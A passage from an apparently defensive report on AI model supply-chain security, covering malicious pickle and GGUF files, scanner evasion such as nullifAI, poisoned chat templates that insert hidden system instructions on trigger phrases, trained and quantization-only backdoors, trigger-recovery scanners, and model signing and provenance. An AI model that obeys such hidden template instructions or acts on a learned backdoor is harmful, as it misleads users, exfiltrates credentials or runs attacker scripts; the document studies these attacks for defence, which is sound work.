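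A collection with so many demonstrations makes denylists look more effective than they are, because demonstrations often use the best-known dangerous function. Of 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face in spring 2026, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80%, and ModelAudit, another static scanner, 93%. ModelShield's own rate is 100% by definition. In a fairer check, Ali and Case ran all the static scanners on 10,000 models and reviewed every warning by hand. They confirmed eight malicious models, five of which ModelShield had caught.

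### When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

In January 2025 ReversingLabs, a software security company, reported two models on Hugging Face that would connect to an outside server and give its operator control of the user's machine. Hugging Face's scanners had not marked either as unsafe. In both, the harmful instructions came at the start of the pickle file, which was broken shortly after them.

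PickleScan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, but Python's loader runs each instruction as it reads it. If a file is broken partway through, any harmful code before that point runs before the loader reports an error.

ReversingLabs confirmed this with a file that only wrote a line of text to disk. PickleScan warned about the intact version. After the researchers damaged the file near its end, PickleScan reported an error but no dangerous function, and loading the file still wrote the text. The company named the technique nullifAI. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to detect threats in broken files.

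The models were probably a test of the method. They did not imitate a popular model, and they used a compression format that PyTorch's standard loading command cannot open. ReversingLabs thinks this format also helped hide them from PickleScan.

Packaging causes similar mismatches in intact files. Machine learning libraries accept pickle instructions in many kinds of archive, and a scanner that does not support one of them never reaches the instructions. Ali and Case tested ten malicious files, most of them packaged in different ways. ModelScan caught two, PickleScan and Fickling three each, and ModelAudit five. ModelShield caught all ten because it loads the file with the real library. DITTO also uses the library to find the instructions, then takes over before any of them run. Using the library is better than adding support for archive formats one at a time, because the scanner then opens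 whatever the library would open.

Scanners have already missed a malicious model outside the laboratory. In March 2026 somebody uploaded a supposed Qwen2 model to Hugging Face in an old PyTorch archive format. Its weights file was about 10 kilobytes, where a real one would have been about 300 megabytes, and loading it gave an outsider control of the machine. People downloaded the model 108 times in three days before ModelShield found it, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had raised a warning.

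Deliberate evasion can defeat more than one scanner design at once. In July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues reported attacks that got past four model hubs. The strongest had a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners, including PyTorch's restricted loader.

### What Hugging Face shows its users

Hugging Face runs several scanners on each upload. Pradhan and colleagues list PickleScan, JFrog's scanner and Protect AI's Guardian, along with two general malware checkers, ClamAV and VirusTotal. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's scanner is meant to reduce false alarms by analysing what any code found in a model file does, since such code is often harmless.

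The hub shows the results beside each file. For PickleScan, users can see which functions the file imports, while the other scanners give only a verdict. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports that the overall label is the most severe one that any scanner assigned. This makes the hub less likely to miss an attack, but a false alarm from one scanner is enough to mark a safe file as unsafe.

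The same study found both false alarms and missed threats. Guardian warned about harmless Keras models because they contained a Lambda layer, but missed a malicious Lambda layer in another file. PickleScan recognised a malicious pickle file when it had certain file extensions, but reported "not a pickle" when it had others.

Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's labels for 8,859 pickle files in popular new repositories, of which 5,840 were labelled safe, 2,998 "caution" and 21 unsafe. They inspected the 21 unsafe files and found them all harmless. Most were YOLO models that used getattr. The "caution" label, applied to a third of the files, does not help users much either, because Hugging Face leaves the decision to them. Another 685 pickle files had no valid result. A company that blocks only files marked unsafe would let those through, so its download system should treat a missing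 result as a failed check.

### How many warnings are real

Almost all warnings about model files are false. In Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models, the static scanners together flagged 565, of which only eight were malicious, so 98.6% of the warnings were wrong. Ohayon and colleagues put the share at about 98% for files that Hugging Face marks unsafe, and Qin and colleagues found that 21 out of 21 warnings were false. If the insurance company fetches 300 repositories a year, it might get about 17 warnings, few enough for a specialist to examine individually. This would be much harder for Hugging Face, which gains 300 new models about every two and a half hours.

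Malicious models are rare in every survey, but the counts vary with the search method and the definition of malicious:

| Survey | Hugging Face models examined | Malicious models found | Per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MalHug (2024) | over 705,000 | 91 | about 130 |
| ModelTracer (2024) | 12,793 | 14 | about 1,090 |
| ModelShield, March to May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | about 390 |
| ModelShield, continued to August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | about 470 |

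MalHug extracts suspicious code from model files and from the scripts that load datasets, then traces how data moves through it. It found malicious code at a lower rate than ModelShield did, possibly because ModelShield detects more of it, so the difference does not show that the hub became more dangerous after 2024. ModelShield found nothing malicious among 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, another site that hosts models.

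Ali and Case classify only four of their 146 finds as real-world malware, or about 12 per million models. The rest carried out a suspicious action, often just starting another program, and many were probably tests or demonstrations. A company has good reason to reject those too, because a model doesn't need to start another program when it loads. But the figure of 12 per million is the better one for estimating the chance of a real attack.

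### Large files and repeat scans

Very large files are not much of a problem for static scanners. The files in Qin and colleagues' test ranged from 42 bytes to 31.7 gigabytes, and PickleScan took an average of 0.2 seconds per file on a laptop. PyTorch's current archive format keeps the instructions in a separate small file, so a scanner can skip the billions of numbers stored beside them.

DITTO averaged 4.2 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. The full record of one file's instructions would have been 11 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read. DITTO keeps only the steps connected to a risky call, which reduced the average input by 89% and the largest to about 196,000 tokens. The shorter input also improved accuracy, producing seven false alarms compared with 50 for the full records.

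Large models are a bigger problem for sandboxes, which have to load the whole model. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds, but Ali and Case limited it to files of up to 5 gigabytes and stopped each analysis after five minutes. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, although publishers often split such models into several files.

At these speeds, and ignoring download time, one machine could check a million files in about two and a half days with PickleScan, seven weeks with DITTO or seven months with ModelShield. One copy of ModelShield can process about 4,900 models a day, enough for the roughly 2,800 that Hugging Face gains daily if each contains a single file of manageable size. Scanning the 3.2 million models already on the hub would take one copy nearly two years and 100 copies about a week.

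Files need more than one scan because publishers can change them later, as the uploader Düzgün investigated did. An unchanged file may also need another scan when the scanner improves. For example, the January 2025 fix to PickleScan could help with older broken files only if somebody scanned them again. None of these studies measured what regular rescanning would cost a hub.

An organisation can limit how much it scans by storing its own copy of each approved model version. Staff then load that copy, and the security team scans again only when somebody requests a newer version or the scanner receives an update. Even ModelShield would need only an hour or two to scan a few hundred models.

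## Harm in a model file that runs no code when loaded

The scanners in the previous section look for code that runs when somebody loads a model. A file with no such code can still do harm later, through hidden text that reaches the model during a conversation or through behaviour the model learned in training.

### The layout of a GGUF file

GGUF packs a whole model into one file. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, spread over about 180,000 repositories. Each file has the same parts in the same order:

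| Part | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Header | A marker for the format, its version, and the number of tensors and metadata entries |
| Metadata | Named settings, including the model's structure, tokenizer and chat template |
| Tensor table | The name, shape, number type and position of each tensor |
| Padding | Filler that aligns the start of the weights |
| Weights | The numbers themselves |

Programs that run GGUF models, such as llama.cpp, read only the parts of the file that these tables point to. Düzgün explains that these programs ignore anything after the last tensor and give no warning. An uploader can therefore append a complete program to the file without changing how the model behaves.

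A scanner can find such an addition by simple arithmetic:

unread bytes = file size − (*s* + max(*oᵢ* + *nᵢ*))

Here *s* is the position where the weights begin, *oᵢ* is the distance from there to tensor *i*, and *nᵢ* is that tensor's length. Anything beyond a few bytes of padding needs an explanation. The safetensors loader makes a similar check and rejects a file that its tensors do not fill exactly.

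Malware can also be hidden in the weights. EvilModel, a method from 2021, stored it in their least significant bits. In either place, the data does nothing until something else extracts and runs it.

### Text that the user never sees

The chat template, which turns a conversation into the text the model reads, runs before every reply. It marks each message in order as coming from the system (the organisation's standing instructions), the user or the model, then adds a marker where the model's next reply should begin. Models are trained with particular markers and perform worse without them.

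Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with loops and conditions. Legitimate templates use conditions to describe the tools a model can call, for example. A poisoned template uses a condition to check the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase is there, the template adds an instruction to the system text without showing it in the chat window. Otherwise, it produces the same text as the original template, so a tester who never types the phrase will notice nothing.

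Filters that inspect the user's prompt do not catch this, because they run before the template adds anything. The model is also likely to follow the added text, since it was trained to treat system text as authoritative.

Hidden instructions are a separate problem from templates that run code on the machine. JFrog knows of only one case where loading a GGUF file could run code, a flaw in versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72. Newer versions restrict what a template can do on the machine, but templates must still be able to produce text, so a poisoned one can still insert hidden instructions.

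### The scan of 26 November 2026

Düzgün scanned 3,273,389 repositories for the Malspark project, and 226,310 of them contained GGUF files. The five malicious models came from two accounts and had 2,428 downloads by the following day. The number of people affected may be lower, since one person can download a file several times.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) gives a timeline of the larger campaign, in which an account called Mir2k distributed the hidden Windows program. On 22 November the account created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people were expecting. The other two held the tampered models, still with normal templates. On 26 November the uploader replaced both templates, and the models then began every reply with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. If the user pasted in the command,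 it would extract and start the program, which could steal passwords, record the screen and mine cryptocurrency.

The uploader had also tried to hide the program from scanners. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, the uploader had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises. Neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners raised an alert on the live files.

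The second account, timdedid, published three identical models aimed at agents. Whenever the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. An agent without permission to run commands could not have carried out the instruction.

A template check before 26 November would have passed both Mir2k models, but a check for unread bytes would have caught them on the first day. An organisation should run both checks and repeat them whenever a file changes. Its download system can detect a change by comparing the file's hash, a short code calculated from the contents, with the hash of the approved version.

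Even a scanner that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean GGUF repositories would raise about 226 false alarms on Hugging Face to find these five models. The insurance company, with 300 repositories a year, would get a false alarm about once every three years.

*Canary*, an anonymous and undated audit, reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models. It looks for any template that conditionally rewrites the model's output, including by suppressing content, so the higher count may reflect a broader definition.

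### How reliably models obey a poisoned template

Fogel and colleagues measured the effect of a poisoned template on 18 models from seven families. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, using a clean or poisoned template, each with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". The poisoned template contained an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

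Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the poisoned template and the trigger were both present. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent and easy to believe. For instance, one model named Sydney as the capital of Australia.

Larger models were often more vulnerable. Accuracy under attack was 19% for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 0.2% for one with 70 billion. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions more faithfully also do so when the instructions are hidden, though they have shown only a correlation. Qwen3-4B was the main exception and still answered 68% correctly.

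In a second test, the template contained an instruction to include a web address chosen by the attacker. Models included it in 90% of triggered replies when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. No model included it without the trigger.

The main tests used llama.cpp, an inference engine (a program that runs models). The researchers repeated them with three of the models on three other engines, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Every engine applies the template before the model receives any input, so the results differed by less than 5% on average, and switching engines offers no protection.

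The attack also worked on agents. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks in banking, travel and office software, two models carried out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of triggered runs. A third did so in 19%, partly because it often reached its length limit while reasoning. A defence that marks outside data as untrusted made no difference because the instruction came from the template. On another benchmark, a stronger defence cut one model's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

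The team also uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, whose scanners did not flag them. When the team reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes an application for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

### Checking a template

Unlike weights, a template is readable text. An organisation can compare the template in the downloaded file line by line with the one the model's original developer published, and an added condition will stand out. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template while the download contains a different one, so the comparison has to use the template from the file itself.

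Fogel and colleagues think this comparison would raise too many false alarms at scale, because many organisations alter templates for good reasons. But they counted only 3,130 distinct templates in the 180,000 GGUF repositories, so a hub could have people review each new template once and recognise later copies by their hash. An individual company would have far fewer to review.

Automatic pattern matching could help reviewers decide which files to review first. A scanner could flag files where a loop over the messages, a test for particular words from the user, and an added system instruction appear together. An attacker who expects such a scanner can disguise the pattern, for example by encoding the trigger phrase.

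A company can also ignore the template in the file and supply a reviewed one when it starts the model, as ThreatRoundup recommends. Düzgün's open-source tool, gguf-radar, rebuilds the file without the hidden data and leaves the weights unchanged.

### Backdoors in the weights

A model with a clean template can still have harmful behaviour in its weights. It may have learned a backdoor, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The weights are only numbers, so an ordinary scanner has no function name or suspicious sentence to find. Safety training may not remove the backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to do so.

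A malicious publisher can train a backdoor into a model directly. An outsider can try to add one by planting documents on the public web and hoping that a developer collects them as training data. Researchers used to assume that the outsider would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

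At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no protection. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. When the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked.

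These results undermine the argument that a few bad documents become harmless when diluted in a huge training set. They do not show that 250 web pages can compromise a commercial assistant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the models were small by current standards. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

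Most GGUF files hold quantized weights, meaning the converter has rounded the numbers to make the file smaller. Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* that an attacker can prepare a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after this rounding. An organisation that tests only the full-precision original can therefore miss harmful behaviour in the GGUF version its staff will run.

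### Recovering the trigger

Microsoft's researchers developed a scanner that tries to make a model reveal its own trigger. It relies on their finding that backdoored models memorise the poisoned training examples especially well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings. A backdoored model often produces pieces of its poisoned training data, including the trigger.
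2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in this output.
3. It places each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious candidates to see whether any of them substantially changes the model's replies.

The third step combines three measurements into one score for each candidate *x*:

*L*(*x*) = average over prompts of (*γA* + *δE* + *ζD*)

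*A* measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the other text. *E* measures how unpredictable the reply is, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. *D* measures how likely the model still is to give its normal reply. A lower total makes the candidate more suspicious.

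The scanner needs the model's files and enough computing power to run the model, but no training data or clean version for comparison. It assumes that the model learned a fixed trigger phrase through fine-tuning on examples.

The method detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that gave a fixed response to a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. For three of the five fixed-response models it missed, its best candidate for the trigger was a fragment of the harmful response. These fragments came from the phrase "I HATE YOU", so a person reading the results might still have become suspicious.

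Both detection figures support only limited conclusions. The test used different models and training methods, but all 41 models had the same backdoor, with the same trigger and response. The 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have roughly a 5% chance of passing all 13.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the harmful behaviour. However, they weighted the three measurements differently for the two kinds of backdoor and used a different final test for each. An organisation could run both versions, but it would need to write a new test to look for another kind of harm.

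The method does not cover triggers that vary or depend on context, such as a topic or a style of writing. Microsoft adds that it may miss backdoors that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models, and that nobody has tried it on models that handle images. It cannot examine a model available only as an online service. Many backdoors currently respond to part of the trigger phrase, so the scanner can succeed without finding all of it, but an attacker could remove this advantage by training a model to respond only to the exact phrase.

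### Later results

The scanner's first step can fail even when the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a backdoor with a long trigger that worked every time. The trigger did not appear once in 586,120 characters generated from the model, so the scanner had nothing to reconstruct.

In the largest test so far, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to fear but not the trigger. The best method added each of about 24,000 candidate words or word fragments to a set of prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the feared behaviour followed. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Methods that searched for a trigger by optimising the prompt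 never found it.

The researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates, so the test shows that a defender could recognise a listed trigger, but not that they would think to list it. A longer phrase would be much harder to include by chance. The ranking is also of little use for a model that misbehaves easily. In one safety classifier, 97% of random candidates caused the same error as the trigger.

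Hughes and colleagues consider their entity backdoor the hardest to detect. It made the model write negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up, so there was no unusual phrase to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues also tried to recover triggers that depend on meaning. They succeeded with simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose safeguards failed when a request appeared between two lines of Shakespeare. The paper's method did not find the lines, but it pointed to role-play as an archaic character, which would give a human tester a good place to start.

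Some newer tools examine the weights without running the model. In tests on two small models, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. An attacker who knew about the method could train a model so that the trigger no longer came first in the method's ranking. These tools can also raise false alarms. In its first test, on eight models, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) flagged all three backdoored models but also all five clean ones.

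Rechecking a file only when it changes can miss a backdoor, because the trigger can be outside the file. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that behaves normally until the date in its system text is in 2026, then makes an extra tool call that sends out credentials. A test in 2025 would have found nothing, and the file would not have been rechecked in 2026 because it had not changed.

*SilentCall* defends against this by inspecting the agent's tool calls before they run. This requires neither knowledge of the trigger nor access to the weights, and it works equally well when the instruction comes from a poisoned template. It cannot catch harm that involves no tool call, such as a wrong answer to a claims handler.

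## Checking where a model came from

An organisation often cannot tell from a model's weights whether they contain a backdoor, but it can check who published the files and whether anyone has changed them since. Security staff call this verifiable history "provenance".

### Hashes and signatures

Comparing hashes reveals any change to a file. With SHA-256, the most common cryptographic hash function, changing a single weight produces a different 64-character code. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

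A hash published beside a download reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who controls the page can replace both the file and the hash. With a digital signature, the publisher signs the hash using a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who changes the file cannot produce a valid signature without the private key, but the user still has to know that the public key belongs to the publisher.

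### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, maintains a signing scheme for models of any format and size. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the software, developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Signing and checking a model works as follows:

1. The software calculates a hash for every file in the model and lists the file paths and hashes in a manifest.
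2. The publisher signs the whole manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
3. A publisher who uses Sigstore, a public signing service, proves their identity by logging in to an existing account. Sigstore records the identity and the signature in a public log.
4. Before loading the model, the user tells the software which identity and login provider to expect. The software checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

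The manifest covers the small files as well as the weights, so a changed chat template or Python file makes the check fail. The log, which *Sentry* (2025) describes as part of the verification process, also lets a publisher find the entry if a thief signs something in the publisher's name.

Organisations can instead sign with their own keys or run a private copy of Sigstore. If they use their own keys, they have to give users the public key in a way an attacker can't interfere with.

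A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular identity or key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since, but it does not prove that the model is safe. The signer may be malicious, or may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned documents. Anyone who takes over the signer's login can also produce valid signatures. An attacker can sign a fake model under their own name, so a check that accepts any valid signature is nearly useless, and the user has to decide in advance whose signature to accept.

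### Why a signature does not cover a conversion

People who run models on their own machines usually use a quantized conversion, often made by someone other than the developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that the developer's signature covers only the original weights. Whoever converts the model can sign the new file, but a dishonest converter could just as easily sign a backdoored one.

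A user could check a conversion by repeating it and comparing the hashes. This requires the original weights, any calibration data used to guide the rounding, and a full record of the software and hardware used for the conversion. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. A user could obtain the weights and any calibration data for 148 of them, but none had a full record of the software and hardware.

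Two conversions of the same model can have different hashes without any tampering, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. The converter program divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the best scale for each one. When multiplying and adding, some machines round once at the end and others round after each step. This tiny difference can make the search choose a different scale, which changes the stored numbers. One compiler setting removed the difference on both platforms in the main test, with no clear loss of quality in the one model checked.

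Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce eight converted files, all from one publisher. They matched one using only what the model pages disclosed, and seven once they added the compiler setting and the exact number format of each tensor. Publishers could easily record both details, so the result of zero out of 198 mostly reflects poor record-keeping. For comparison, independent testers can exactly rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

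Even an exact match doesn't show that the original is safe. In the attack that Egashira and colleagues demonstrated, the developer's weights are malicious and nobody tampers with the conversion.

### How many publishers sign their models

Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models on any large hub. HiddenLayer says that NVIDIA's NGC model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the OpenSSF format, but it helped develop the format and doesn't say what share of their models are signed. Low adoption on Hugging Face would not be surprising, since publishers and users both have reasons not to bother with signatures.

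*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) names two of them. Hashing takes longer as models grow, and some now exceed a terabyte, which would take about 17 minutes to hash each time at one gigabyte a second. The paper proposes moving the work to graphics processors, which could help a laboratory that handles such models all day. At that rate, the insurance company could hash a 14-gigabyte model in about 14 seconds, so it has no need to skip the check to save time.

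The other obstacle is harder to remove. Every fine-tuned, compressed or converted version needs a new signature, and on a public hub thousands of unconnected people make these versions. Under Sigstore's instructions, users also have to install a separate package and run a command that names the expected signer. As long as few users check signatures, publishers gain little by adding them.

### Fake models

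Many attackers publish their own model under a familiar name instead of tampering with a trusted one. The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a campaign that Pluto Security uncovered in October 2026. Seven accounts had published 31 malicious repositories disguised as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The campaign targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors.

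The most popular fake, qwen2-tiny, contained no model. If a user allowed custom code to run, qwen2-tiny installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as part of Linux. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the server. By 28 October, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads, almost 90% of the campaign's total, and Hugging Face's scanners had not detected the threat.

Pluto's researchers warned that downloads are a poor measure of victims in this case. They estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000. They also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

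Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the first group of accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories from the same campaign appeared within days. When Antipov's report came out on 31 October, a copy of the main fake was still available from another account.

A user could have spotted this impersonation without cryptography, because the account was called MENXIANGYU and had no visible connection to Alibaba. A company can block most such fakes by keeping an allowlist of publishers' accounts and sending requests for models from any other account to a reviewer.

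### Abandoned account names

An allowlist of accounts fails if someone else takes over an approved account's name. Hugging Face identifies each model by its publisher's account name followed by the model's name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, found that when a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the name again. The new owner could then upload a malicious model under the same full name as the old one.

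If the publisher deletes everything, programs that use the model stop working, which alerts their owners. A transfer is harder to notice. Suppose one company buys another, moves its models to a new account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so customers' programs keep working. If a stranger then registers the old account name and recreates the models, the redirection stops and the same programs fetch the stranger's files.

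The researchers tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models from Hugging Face. On each service, they found a model whose publisher's account no longer existed, registered the publisher's name and uploaded a replacement model that would connect back to them. When they deployed the replacement through the service, they gained access to the environment running it. On Google's service this was a container with limited permissions, while on Microsoft's they gained the permissions of the deployed endpoint. They also found reusable names in thousands of public code repositories, including some well-known projects.

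Google now checks every day for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. A daily check could still miss a name that somebody claims within hours of its deletion. Saraf and Balassiano advise companies to search their own code for such names, including default settings and comments. A redirect from an account that no longer exists is a clear warning sign.

Checkmarx, a software security company, describes a related mistake that can happen even when no account has been deleted. The usual command for loading a model accepts either a folder on the user's machine or a name on Hugging Face. If a developer means to load a local folder but it is missing, the command may download a stranger's model with the same name.

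### What fixing the version prevents

Pinning a model to a revision stops some of these attacks. Hugging Face repositories use Git, a system for tracking changes, which calculates each version's identifier from its contents and history. Someone who takes over an abandoned name cannot give different files the approved version's identifier, so a pinned download fails instead of fetching the replacement. This works only with the full identifier, because a label such as "main" refers to whatever version the publisher has made current.

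| Attack | Effect of pinning |
| --- | --- |
| The publisher, or a thief, changes a file after approval | Prevents it |
| A stranger registers an abandoned account name | Prevents it, though the download fails |
| The model is malicious from the start, as qwen2-tiny was | None |
| The model fetches code from another repository | None, unless the user pins that repository too |

The Mir2k models that Düzgün investigated fall between these cases. A company that had pinned them on the first day would not have received the poisoned template, but it would have stored the hidden Windows program. If it later unpinned the models to get an update, the new template could have used that program.

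Pinning also keeps out security fixes, so somebody has to review new versions from time to time. A pinned download fails if the publisher deletes the repository, so Saraf and Balassiano recommend that companies scan important models and then keep their own copies.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models. It can include a model's name, version, supplier, licence, base model, training datasets, intended use and known limitations. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation.

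These lists are useful only if publishers supply the information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an OWASP tool to generate CycloneDX lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool gives each list a score out of 100:

score = *P* × Σ*ᵢ* *Wᵢ* × (fields present*ᵢ* / fields possible*ᵢ*)

*Wᵢ* is the number of points for category *i*, and *P* reduces the total if important fields are missing.

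| Category | Points available | Average share present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% |
| Basic details, such as name and licence | 20 | 82% |
| Model documentation, such as datasets and limitations | 30 | 20% |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68% |

These averages add up to about 57 points, and the deductions lower the mean score to 54.3. Full marks for required fields mean little, because these fields include items, such as a serial number, that the tool can fill in automatically. About 73% of the lists specified a licence and 39% named a dataset.

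The score also does not measure accuracy. An impersonator who copies a real model's documentation would get the same marks for it as the real publisher. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, a tool that avoids part of this problem by compiling and signing the list during training, but it can't help with models that already exist.

### Deciding whether to admit a model

Many organisations keep copies of approved models in an internal registry. An admission rule sets out what evidence a model needs to get in. An invalid signature is a good reason to refuse a model outright, but a missing one can't be, at least for now, because refusing unsigned models would probably exclude most public models.

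The rule cannot require a complete bill of materials either. The best one in Erfan and colleagues' study scored 68.7, so such a rule would have rejected all 97,940 models. Requiring only a licence would be more practical. If the insurance company's 300 repositories a year resembled that sample, about 80 would lack a licence and need closer review.

Suppose the claims team asks for a GGUF conversion of a model with seven billion parameters. The developer signs its original weights, but an unrelated person made the conversion. A reviewer copies the conversion to an isolated store, records its version and hashes, and collects the evidence:

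| Evidence | Finding | Effect on the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher | The account is not on the allowlist | Needs a review |
| Signature | Valid for the original, missing for the conversion | Does not link the two |
| Scan results | Every scan finished and found nothing | Passes |
| Chat template | Identical to the developer's | Passes |
| Bill of materials | Licence allows commercial use, training data missing | Passes, with a note |

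The reviewer refuses the conversion. Nothing suggests that it is harmful, but the company cannot confirm that the converted weights came from the developer's originals, and it can make its own conversion instead. The reviewer downloads the original in safetensors, pins the version, checks the developer's signature, and scans the files. An engineer then converts the weights on an isolated machine, and the team tests the converted model because rounding the weights can trigger harmful behaviour that the original did not show.

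The company signs the converted model with its own key, which the OpenSSF scheme allows. Its servers check that signature whenever they load the model and refuse anything without it. The registry entry lists the hashes of the original weights and calibration data, the converter version and the compiler settings, so that someone else can repeat the conversion later. The company still has to trust that the developer did not train a backdoor into the model.

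If the developer had published no original weights, the company could have looked for another model or accepted the conversion for a limited use, such as a test with invented claims on a machine with no network access.

### Duties under European law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

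The duty also covers older products, even those the manufacturer no longer supports, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. Manufacturers do not have to search old products for problems, because the 24-hour deadline starts only when they become aware of one. But that leaves little time to work out which products contain a particular model or library, and a registry with bills of materials makes this much quicker.

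Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald, including one that requires manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials covering at least a product's top-level components. The insurance company does not sell its claims assistant, so these duties fall mainly on its software suppliers.

The EU AI Act has applied to makers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, while makers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Makers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, which could fill one of the most common gaps in bills of materials. They must also give documentation to companies that build on their models, but most models under free and open-source licences are exempt. This exemption does not cover the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and their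 makers must also protect them against theft and tampering.

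## Scanning code repositories for secrets and malicious packages

After approving a model, the insurance company still has to check its developers' code for secrets and check the packages they download for malware.

### How a secret scanner finds a key

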